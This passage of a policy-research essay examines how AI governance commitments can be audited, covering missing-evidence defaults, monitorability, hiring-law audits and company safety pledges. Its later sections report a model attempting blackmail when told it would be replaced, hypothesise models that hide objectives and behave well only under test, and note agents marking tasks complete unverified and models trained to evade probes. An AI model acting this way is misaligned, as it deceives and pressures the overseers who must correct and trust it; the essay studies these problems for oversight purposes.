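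They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. The courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them. In 2015, a California court reasoned that patents and published articles described the program's method well enough.

A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. The defence had pointed to a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's source code had uncovered an undocumented design choice that was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Even that audit had depended on a court order in an earlier case.

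Winning access to evidence may not be enough, because records may already have been deleted and search results can be lost. In a Canadian immigration case, the authorities had deleted the relevant spreadsheets every day. In its copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the New York Times reported spending more than 150 hours on machines that OpenAI had set up, gathering evidence from OpenAI's training data. The news publishers then lost all their programs and search results on one of the machines, and each side blamed the other for the loss.

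Lawsuits over disputed evidence show that a claimant who relies on a court has to identify the record, persuade a judge to order its release and hope that it still exists. We can't tell from these cases how often companies cooperate voluntarily, and the TrueAllele figures concern a single product.

#### Making records later

The main challenge to the remaining premise is forensic reconstruction, which pieces events together from whatever traces survive. Reconstruction works best on things that last. If the developer has kept the June model, a reviewer can test it in September and learn a good deal about what it could do in June, but can't tell from the model whether the developer tested it in May.

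Nian and colleagues accept that analysis after the fact "cannot recreate evidence that was never captured or protected", but they describe a method that recovers some information without logs. When several agents work together, software hides a statistical signal in the text each one writes. An auditor who has the registry of signals can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In the main tests, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, its attribution rate was 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

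The method can't check whether the agents followed a policy, and it can't repair a record that someone has altered. It also works only if someone planted the signal before the agents ran, so it is another way of creating a record at the time, and the premise still holds.

Brandes points out that an account written after the fact may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. American courts similarly judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Records made at the time can also be false. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

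The premise about control is probably the weakest of the three, because mail providers, cloud companies and customers hold copies of many records. But where an outsider holds a suitable copy, naming it in the obligation should be easy, and the obligation then no longer counts as non-auditable.

### Two objections

The objection that missing evidence is not a breach is correct, but it is compatible with the default. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions with AI coding agents, in which the agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. For 186 of these (57.8%), it found no test or other verification between the edit and the completion mark. This left those items unproved but didn't show that the work was unfinished, and much of it may have been fine.

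Readers may still take "non-auditable" as an accusation. This is less likely if whoever applies the label also states what is missing, such as "names no record of the release date", so that the company can see what to fix.

A more serious objection is that the label rewards parties who avoid naming evidence. Suppose two developers promise to test every model. One names its test records as evidence, and a reviewer finds that it missed one model in ten. The other names no evidence and receives the label "non-auditable". The candid developer looks worse, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to be vague.

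Regulators and customers can reduce this reward by giving no credit for a non-auditable promise. A bank choosing between the two developers, for example, could ignore the second one's promise. But the second developer is still better off if being caught in a breach would hurt it more than losing credit for the promise. For legal duties, it is better for the legislature or regulator to name the hook, since the party under the duty may gain from leaving it out. Voluntary pledges have no equivalent solution unless a customer or regulator has enough leverage to insist on a hook.

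### Two rival defaults

Instead of leaving the matter open, one could presume that a party complied until someone proves otherwise. Courts often start from roughly this position in suits for damages, where the claimant usually bears the burden of proof. This includes the duty to produce evidence (the burden of production) and the duty to convince the court (the burden of persuasion). *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains what someone harmed by an AI product has to prove. Under fault-based rules, they in principle have to prove that the defendant caused the damage negligently. Under product liability, they have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

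Presuming compliance protects people from being punished on mere suspicion, which matters most when the penalty is severe. It is a poor way to assess companies' claims, because the company that keeps the fewest records is the hardest to contradict. The catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe makes this problem worse.

The opposite approach is to count missing evidence against the record-keeper. In law, a judge or jury can draw an adverse inference, meaning an unfavourable conclusion, from the absence of evidence. Courts can also impose sanctions for spoliation, the destruction of evidence, and can shift the burden of proof to the party better able to supply the evidence.

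American patent law goes furthest in this direction for manufacturing processes, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Once a patent holder has made a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer must prove that it made the product by some other process. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues for the same treatment of AI training, on the grounds that only the developer holds the records of where its training data came from. *Are ChatGPT and Other Similar Systems the Modern Lernaean Hydras of AI?* (2023) draws a comparison with mixed assets, citing a US appeals court ruling that a party who knew that assets would be mixed together can bear the burden of proof. Both papers argue by analogy for how courts should treat AI developers, but they don't show that courts already do so.

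An adverse inference stops a firm from benefiting when it provides no evidence, but it can also penalize a firm that lost the evidence by accident. The firm that lost an hour of its server's log while moving its storage would look guilty of whatever happened in that hour. A company that doesn't know which records it will need can protect itself only by keeping everything, which risks exposing sensitive data. Khan and K S found strings resembling passwords or other credentials in 1,326 raw records, spread across 16 of their 45 sessions.

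The defaults suit different stages, so they conflict less than they appear to. The non-auditable default is useful when someone writes an obligation or decides whether to rely on it. Once the obligation names a record, the party has fair warning, and a court or regulator can reasonably hold an unexplained failure to produce that record against the party. Even then, the auditor should report the underlying conduct as undecidable and leave the inference to the court or regulator. Presumed compliance is still appropriate when someone wants to punish a party under an obligation that never named any records.

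Cen and colleagues suggest also using the adverse inference in disputes over access. A company that considers its secrets too sensitive to disclose could accept the inference instead of opening its files.

### The default in technical specifications

People can leave open how to treat missing evidence, but a program needs an explicit rule. Several 2026 specifications for AI agents and automated tests have adopted some version of the default.

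*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions under which an action proposed by an AI system, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead. Each action comes with a list of evidence obligations, and it can proceed only if every item has the status "valid". For instance, if a transfer requires a current approval and the approval has expired, the system refuses the transfer even though nobody has misbehaved. The specification has separate statuses for unknown, missing, expired and conflicting evidence, so an operator can see what went wrong. A local policy may add obligations to the list but can't remove or weaken those in the main policy.

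A "valid" status doesn't mean the evidence is true. The specification has also had little testing. The sample program from Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, produced the specified results in 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks. This shows the rules can run as software, but not that they make real transfers safer.

A naive program would report a pass when the list of obligations is empty, because "every obligation on the list has been met" is true of an empty list. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) rules this out for tests that involve several devices. In one of the paper's motivating cases, a phone should have opened an application page, but the checker passed the phone after looking at a screenshot from a payment terminal. The paper's specification ties each obligation to the right device and attempt. If suitable evidence is missing,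 the result is uncertain, and the test fails only on contrary evidence.

Liu and colleagues also note that a strict default can be abused: "Never returning PASS is trivially safe." An assessor who labelled everything non-auditable would never wrongly certify compliance, but would be useless. They therefore count both the passes a checker awards wrongly and those it awards correctly.

A checker can apparently be strict about evidence without withholding every pass. In a controlled study of 2,304 claims, a baseline checker wrongly passed 160 claims and passed only 76% of those that deserved it. A checker that first worked out which records belonged together passed every deserving claim and no others. However, the study fixed the rules for matching records, and in practice they aren't fixed. On physical devices, a related checker passed all 27 deserving claims but wrongly passed three other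 claims out of 80.

Some formats lack this safeguard against empty records. Brandes found that the format he had designed for decision records accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank.

Huang calls an obligation "addressed" if some configured method could check it, and "established" only if the results meet a standard fixed for that obligation. A company that buys monitoring software has therefore addressed an obligation but not yet established it. Huang's ledger also records checks that nobody has run separately from checks that ran and found nothing.

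Evidence about one system doesn't carry over to another either. The rule about restoring phone lines remained unmet on the original agent, which had 30 violations. Huang counts it as established for a version with a gate that blocks forbidden restorations, as long as every restoration request passes through the gate.

A single system may need more than one default. In *RUNTIMETICKETS*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) built a gate that checks what an AI agent sends out while it runs third-party add-on packages. If the gate lacks a fact it needs, it holds the message back. After the run, a separate program audits the records and reports each obligation as supported, violated or unknown. If a fact is missing, the audit reports "unknown", never "violated". Different defaults make sense here because the user can release a wrongly held message an hour later, but a false finding of breach may be much harder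 to undo.

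## Why some obligations leave no usable evidence

Naming a record is often enough to fix an obligation that lacks an evidence hook, but for some obligations no record could settle whether the party complied. The obligation may set no amount or deadline, or it may let the party decide whether it applies. Compliance may depend on a judgement about quality or about someone's thoughts. The obligation may also require the absence of something that tests can't reveal.

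### No amount or no deadline

If a developer promises to publish its testing method but sets no deadline, it can always say that publication is still to come. Even an auditor with a complete record of the developer's actions so far couldn't show that it had broken the promise.

This problem is familiar in runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules. The checking program, called a monitor, has a record of only the events so far. A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes certain after finitely many events. "The developer never releases an untested model" is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo an untested release. ("Safety" here does not refer to whether the model is dangerous.) A rule is a liveness property if every finite record could still continue in a way that satisfies it, as with "the developer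 eventually publishes its method". Safety properties are easy to monitor and liveness properties are not, according to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023).

A record can at least confirm that a developer has kept the promise to publish, because publication fulfils it. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a co-safety property as a rule that, whenever it is satisfied, can be shown to be satisfied after finitely many events. They count both safety and co-safety properties as monitorable, meaning that, whatever has happened so far, some finite series of further events would show whether the rule is satisfied or violated. "The developer eventually reports every incident" isn't monitorable if incidents can keep occurring, because a missing report may still arrive and another incident may follow any number of reports.

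| Promise | Could a complete record show that the developer kept it? | Could it show that the developer broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish our testing method" | Yes, on publication | No |
| "We will never release an untested model" | No, a later release could break it | Yes |
| "We will report every incident" | No | No |
| "We will report every incident in 2026 within 30 days" | Yes, by the end of January 2027 | Yes |

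Researchers haven't agreed on one definition of monitorability. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) finds serious errors in some widely cited definitions and treats monitorability as a spectrum. An auditor needs to know which verdicts a rule allows. A promise is of little use to someone who suspects a breach if records can show that it was kept but never that it was broken.

If a rule says only that something must happen "eventually", someone has to choose a deadline, because it can't be deduced from the rule. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) observes that every rule has a best safety approximation, the tightest safety property that follows from it, which a monitor can check under mild assumptions. But for "eventually", that property permits every possible history, so checking it would never reveal a violation.

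#### OpenAI's 20% pledge

An obligation may leave no usable evidence even when it includes a number and a date. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips.

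The pledge fixed a percentage and a four-year period, but the announcement didn't give the total amount of compute, a unit for measuring it, or a schedule within that period. The recipient was also unclear. The opening summary mentioned the new team and promised the compute to "this effort", while the body promised it to the problem as a whole and said many teams were expected to contribute.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That month, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to 20%, and OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest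 hardware. OpenAI has said in a letter that it continues to uphold the commitment.

These reports are good evidence that the team received much less than its members expected, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had to provide the compute at an even rate, the team should have received a little over 4% of the total by the time it was disbanded, so a share of 1% or 2% fell short, but that share was on schedule if OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the fourth year. Disbanding the team didn't necessarily break the pledge either, since the pledge arguably allowed other teams to use the compute.

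The four-year period also allowed a long delay. If the pledge meant a fifth of the hours that the chips secured by July 2023 could run over four years, OpenAI could have given alignment researchers nothing for more than three years and still kept the pledge by giving them all of those chips from mid-September 2026.

A better pledge would have stated the total in chip-hours and promised at least 1.25% of it in each of the sixteen quarters, which adds up to 20%. A reviewer could have checked the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips against the cloud provider's usage data, and found a shortfall within three months. But the logs wouldn't show whether the work helped to solve the problem. A job labelled "alignment research" might mostly make a product more useful, and researchers could disagree in good faith about the label.

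### A trigger that the obliged party judges

New York City's Local Law 144 requires unusually clear evidence of compliance. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must post the results of a yearly, independent bias audit on its website, where anyone can look for them.

But the duty applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other considerations. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give a score. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one would have to commission an audit.

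For that study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers in the months after the law took effect in July 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool. The study couldn't establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a report had broken the law, because the investigators couldn't tell which of them had a duty to publish one. The paper calls this result "null compliance". Some employers may have used no automated tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the law. Others may have completed an audit and kept it private because they considered publication riskier than a fine.

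Public audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Employers' discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with low ratios also had a reason to keep them private, because publishing them could invite a discrimination claim under other laws even though Local Law 144 doesn't forbid them.

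Even when employers published their audits, the city missed apparent defects. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's examination of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department hadn't followed its own review workbook. It also relied on complaints to find violations, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. These counts concern weak enforcement and don't show how many employers without a published audit were required to publish one.

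The city could remove much of the discretion by tying the obligation to a purchase. Every employer that bought software to score, rank or filter applicants would have to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it needed none. Vendors would file lists of their customers, and any employer that appeared on a list but had filed nothing would be in breach. Outsiders still couldn't verify an explanation such as "our recruiters treat the score as one factor among many". The department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which may help, but recruiters can behave differently on an ordinary day. The city could instead require an audit from every purchaser, but it would then be regulating many tools that barely influence a decision.

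#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer's own framework can have the same weakness. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report for the release, described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold.

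The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which holds large AI developers to the safety frameworks they publish. Fortune (2026) reports the allegation that the "High" rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, which OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place before release. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's side lists the case under "Evading the rules" and objects that companies write the standards by which others grade them.

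OpenAI told Fortune that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in its safety report. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't consider GPT-5.3-Codex to have that autonomy.

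More logs probably wouldn't resolve this dispute, which is mainly about what the framework required. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start, and an ambiguous sentence doesn't prove a breach. But OpenAI published the clarification in the report on the model whose compliance was in question, so outsiders couldn't treat that reading as a rule set in advance. The narrower reading also requires OpenAI to make a second judgement, about autonomy, before the safeguards become compulsory. A court or someone else with authority would have to choose a reading before an auditor could reach a verdict.

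The framework could make the published rating the trigger for safeguards: "If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity for any reason, we will apply the following safeguards before anyone outside the company uses it." An auditor could then compare the date of the rating with the dates on which the safeguards and outside access began. However, a developer that was unsure about a model might avoid rating it "High" because the rating would oblige it to apply the safeguards. An outside evaluator's score could serve as a second trigger, but somebody would still have to choose the tests, and a weak test could miss a dangerous capability.

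### Evaluative words and states of mind

Some words in an obligation, such as "reasonable", have no definite meaning until a person applies them to a case. Some duties that use these words can still be checked, since courts regularly decide whether conduct was reasonable. But two competent people can read the same complete record and reach different verdicts. If a developer tested a model for two weeks, one expert might consider that reasonable while another might have expected two months.

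Research on software agents offers a way to sort these cases. In the 2000s, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum worked on enforcing rules among such agents and classified norms by how far a computer can verify them. A computer can verify some norms directly and others only after somebody adds data or a mechanism for the purpose. It cannot verify the rest.

Applied to a person who approves an AI agent's emails, the classes look like this:

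| Requirement | Can a computer verify it? |
|---|---|
| The approver signed in and approved this recipient and attachment | Yes, from the permission log |
| The approver kept the attachment open for at least a minute | Only if somebody adds software to record this |
| The approver understood the attachment | No |

The second requirement is a poor substitute for the third, since the approver could open the file without reading it. Moving an obligation into a more verifiable class often changes what it requires.

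The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that the Act neither defines how accurate an interpretation must be nor names a way to verify it. A company might supply saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output most. These could satisfy a permissive reading of the Act without giving good reason to believe that the overseer understands the system.

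Testing the overseer would be better. Suppose the obligation were "Each month, the system will insert 50 faulty requests among the real ones, and each overseer must reject at least 45". A log could show that this obligation had been breached. A reviewer would also have to check that the faults were varied and realistic, because otherwise an overseer could pass by learning to spot one kind of mistake. Good results would show that the overseer noticed such faults fairly reliably, but not whether they understood a particular request they approved, or how carefully they worked when no test was likely.

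A legislature can keep a broad duty of "reasonable testing" and add a checkable minimum, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. An auditor could detect a breach of the minimum from the test reports alone. Meeting the minimum wouldn't establish that the testing was reasonable, and a court would still have to decide that. If the list replaced the broad duty, developers could run only the listed tests even when they knew of a danger those tests didn't cover.

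### The absence of a hidden property

An obligation may require a developer to show that its model has no hidden objective, a goal it conceals in some situations and pursues in others. Tests can disprove this claim. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in which the model had access to a fictional company's email. The model learned that the company planned to replace it and that an executive was having an affair, and it attempted blackmail. One such result is enough to show that a model can behave this way.

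Clean test results can't prove that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model has none, and another will insert security flaws into software once it is working for a real customer. If the second model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, both models produce the same transcripts. By Zhao's two-histories argument, a sound rule that uses only those transcripts can't return "supported". A second, independent log wouldn't help as it did with the emails, because the test logs may already be complete and accurate, and the missing evidence concerns situations that nobody tested.

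Tests can still be useful despite this argument, because auditors can often manage without certainty. If a model with a hidden objective had a 1 in 100 chance of revealing it in each test, it would pass 500 independent tests less than 1% of the time, so passing all 500 would be strong evidence against such an objective. But nobody can verify the 1 in 100 figure for a model that hasn't yet revealed a hidden objective, and a model that detected every test would pass all 500. Seth and Sankarapu accept that regulators in aviation and medicine rely on probabilities, but argue that experts in those fields understand the likely failures much better.

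In some experiments, models from several developers distinguished tests from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't imply that a model behaves worse outside tests.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers can help an auditor. AI researchers call the usefulness of this text for detecting misbehaviour "monitorability", a term that has a different meaning in runtime verification. A remark such as "this looks like a test" is valuable evidence, but its absence is weaker evidence, because the reasoning is also output and may leave out whatever matters. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, measurements inside reasoning models showed the intention to refuse a request dropping sharply partway through the reasoning, which someone watching only the output wouldn't have seen.

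#### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence depends on and the access that independent checkers have. They measure both on a five-level scale from earlier research.

| Level | What the checker can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's output in response to chosen inputs |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model as well |
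| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input) |
| White-box | The full model, its training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can obtain through its legal powers |

A safety claim is called fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference that the claim requires. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, the claim "This model has no hidden objective" would be fragile if it rested only on the developer's test results.

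The paper's inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen cover laws, standards and guidelines since 2019. The other four, included for comparison, cover an OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, a vetoed Californian bill and developers' own safety frameworks. A row is green if checkers routinely have the necessary access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if checking it would require access that independent checkers don't have at scale. The paper judges what access checkers have by the highest level routinely available to four outside evaluators under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. No row is green for every kind of claim. Sixteen are amber, three are red, Singapore's testing scheme is part green and part amber, and the UN resolution has no colour.

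The colours depend heavily on the coders' judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text, and they wrongly describe one of those four, SB 53, as having no civil penalties. They gave SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models the same access code (behavioural evidence plus documents), but coloured SB 53 red and the EU rules amber. They say SB 53 is red because it assumes developers can establish the absence of dangerous properties. Yet by their own account, the law explicitly requires a report on risk assessment and the disclosure of incidents, and an auditor can check whether a developer published a report.

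The paper tests its main finding by recolouring the five most debatable amber rows, and a gap remains for claims about hidden properties. This is unsurprising, because the coders assumed from the start that behavioural evidence can't support such claims. The argument about identical transcripts supports the conclusion better than the inventory does. The inventory is more useful as a reminder that the gap depends on what is being claimed. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for limits on bias, robustness to specified inputs and the presence of a capability. Singapore's scheme does comparatively well because it mostly involves claims of this kind.

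#### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, could distinguish two models whose outputs are the same. One of its tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in a model's activations. In a study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if 10 responses in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 100 honest ones.

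In another experiment, several teams tried to find an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data clearly outperformed a team with neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools. Finding a planted objective also doesn't show how often the same methods would miss one that arose by accident. Both experiments relied on internal access that independent checkers don't usually have under current rules.

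But sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's activations into understandable features, have done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks and no better than random baselines on others. A developer could also train a model to pass a known probe without changing how it behaves for customers.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that combines three kinds of internal evidence. A probe must detect the relevant pattern, disabling the components involved must change the behaviour, and a comparison must show that the pattern emerged during safety training. An independent checker would reproduce all three inside secure hardware and publish the result even if unfavourable. Seth and Sankarapu currently consider only the probes and smaller-scale versions of the disabling test feasible, on models well below frontier size.

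The pilot accepts only claims that a checker can confirm or reject using a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons". This restriction is sensible, but it excludes a bare claim that the model has no hidden objective. Even a successful pilot would not verify the kind of claim that the paper uses to motivate the pilot.

A developer could make a narrower claim, such as "In 2,000 runs of the listed tests on this version, an outside evaluator observed no attempt at sabotage, and we have published every run in which the model mentioned being tested." A reviewer could check this claim against the evaluator's logs, though it would cover only the listed tests.

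Alternatively, the obligation could restrict what the model is able to do, whatever its objectives. For example, a developer might promise that no code written by the model will reach its training systems without passing through a gate and receiving a named engineer's approval. An auditor could check that promise against the gate's log and the systems' change history. These records wouldn't show whether the model had a hidden objective, or whether the engineer would recognise a carefully disguised flaw.

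## What unaudited commitments have achieved

Since 2023, AI companies have made many public promises that nobody audited. Most of the evidence on what these promises achieved comes from researchers who compared them with what the companies chose to publish. This method can show that a company did something it had promised, but rarely that it did nothing.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, mark AI-generated images and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government created no mechanism for monitoring compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public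 documents to assess how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. One indicator was whether the company had a program for detecting insider threats. They then gathered what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

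The companies earned 53% of the available points on average. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (looking for flaws by attacking the model) | 35% |
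| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, and its introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for protecting model weights. The detailed scores, however, give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

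A company can score zero without having broken its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found insufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. In Zhao's terms for claims about AI agents, most zeros are "undecidable" and few, if any, are "contradicted".

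Some companies may also have scored zero on commitments that never applied. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The study scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and some of those models may not have been powerful enough to be covered.

The points awarded need to be interpreted as carefully as the zeros. Many companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content because they made no audio or image models, though the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit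 for any constructive step because the commitment to "protecting children" doesn't specify how much is enough.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations. They would have agreed on about 50% if each had awarded half the points at random, so the scoring was far from arbitrary, but it left a lot to judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

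#### Whether the commitments changed anything

The study can't show how much of this behaviour the commitments caused, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. The first group of signatories averaged 69% and the second 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

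Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four of the signatories founded in July 2023, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet their commitments, and these may have raised its members' scores. But its six members are also among the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write documentation.

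Sharing information with the government is a more telling case because it brings a company little publicity. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Meta claimed to have met this commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for information beyond what a company had made public.

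Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- A commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion.
- It should be directed at companies for which it makes sense. Protecting model weights means little to a company that develops no models.
- It should let the public verify what happened, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each commitment.

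The first comes close to requiring an evidence hook. The third would give outsiders something to read, but they would still rely on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues disagreed with several such accounts. Salesforce, for example, counted its program of rewards for reporting security flaws toward its commitment but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

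At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

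Anybody can check the promise to publish, because the required record is the publication itself. The promise also had a deadline, the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Yet according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in November 2025, including all three of the Chinese companies it discusses. Twelve in 20 is a respectable rate for a promise with no penalty. But Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so they can't account for all twelve.

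The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check. Each company sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models. If a company decided that a model fell just below a threshold, outsiders would usually see only that the model was released.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, which they concede may be natural in a field with so little experience of risk management. Their more important finding for an auditor is that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. The twelve companies had kept a checkable promise to publish frameworks, but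 the commitments in those frameworks are often hard to check.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind, and its history shows what can happen to a strong promise without an audit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version defined levels of capability and specified the safeguards that each level would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy's wording was slightly softer. In the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

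Under that trigger, Anthropic itself judged how capable its models were and whether its safeguards were adequate, so an outsider would have had trouble showing that the company should pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Firstpost quotes Anthropic as confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" scaling or delay new models, even if development outpaced its safety measures. In a statement to Business Insider, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

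Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Critics thought it was more than an impression. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, recalled Anthropic employees insisting in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless.

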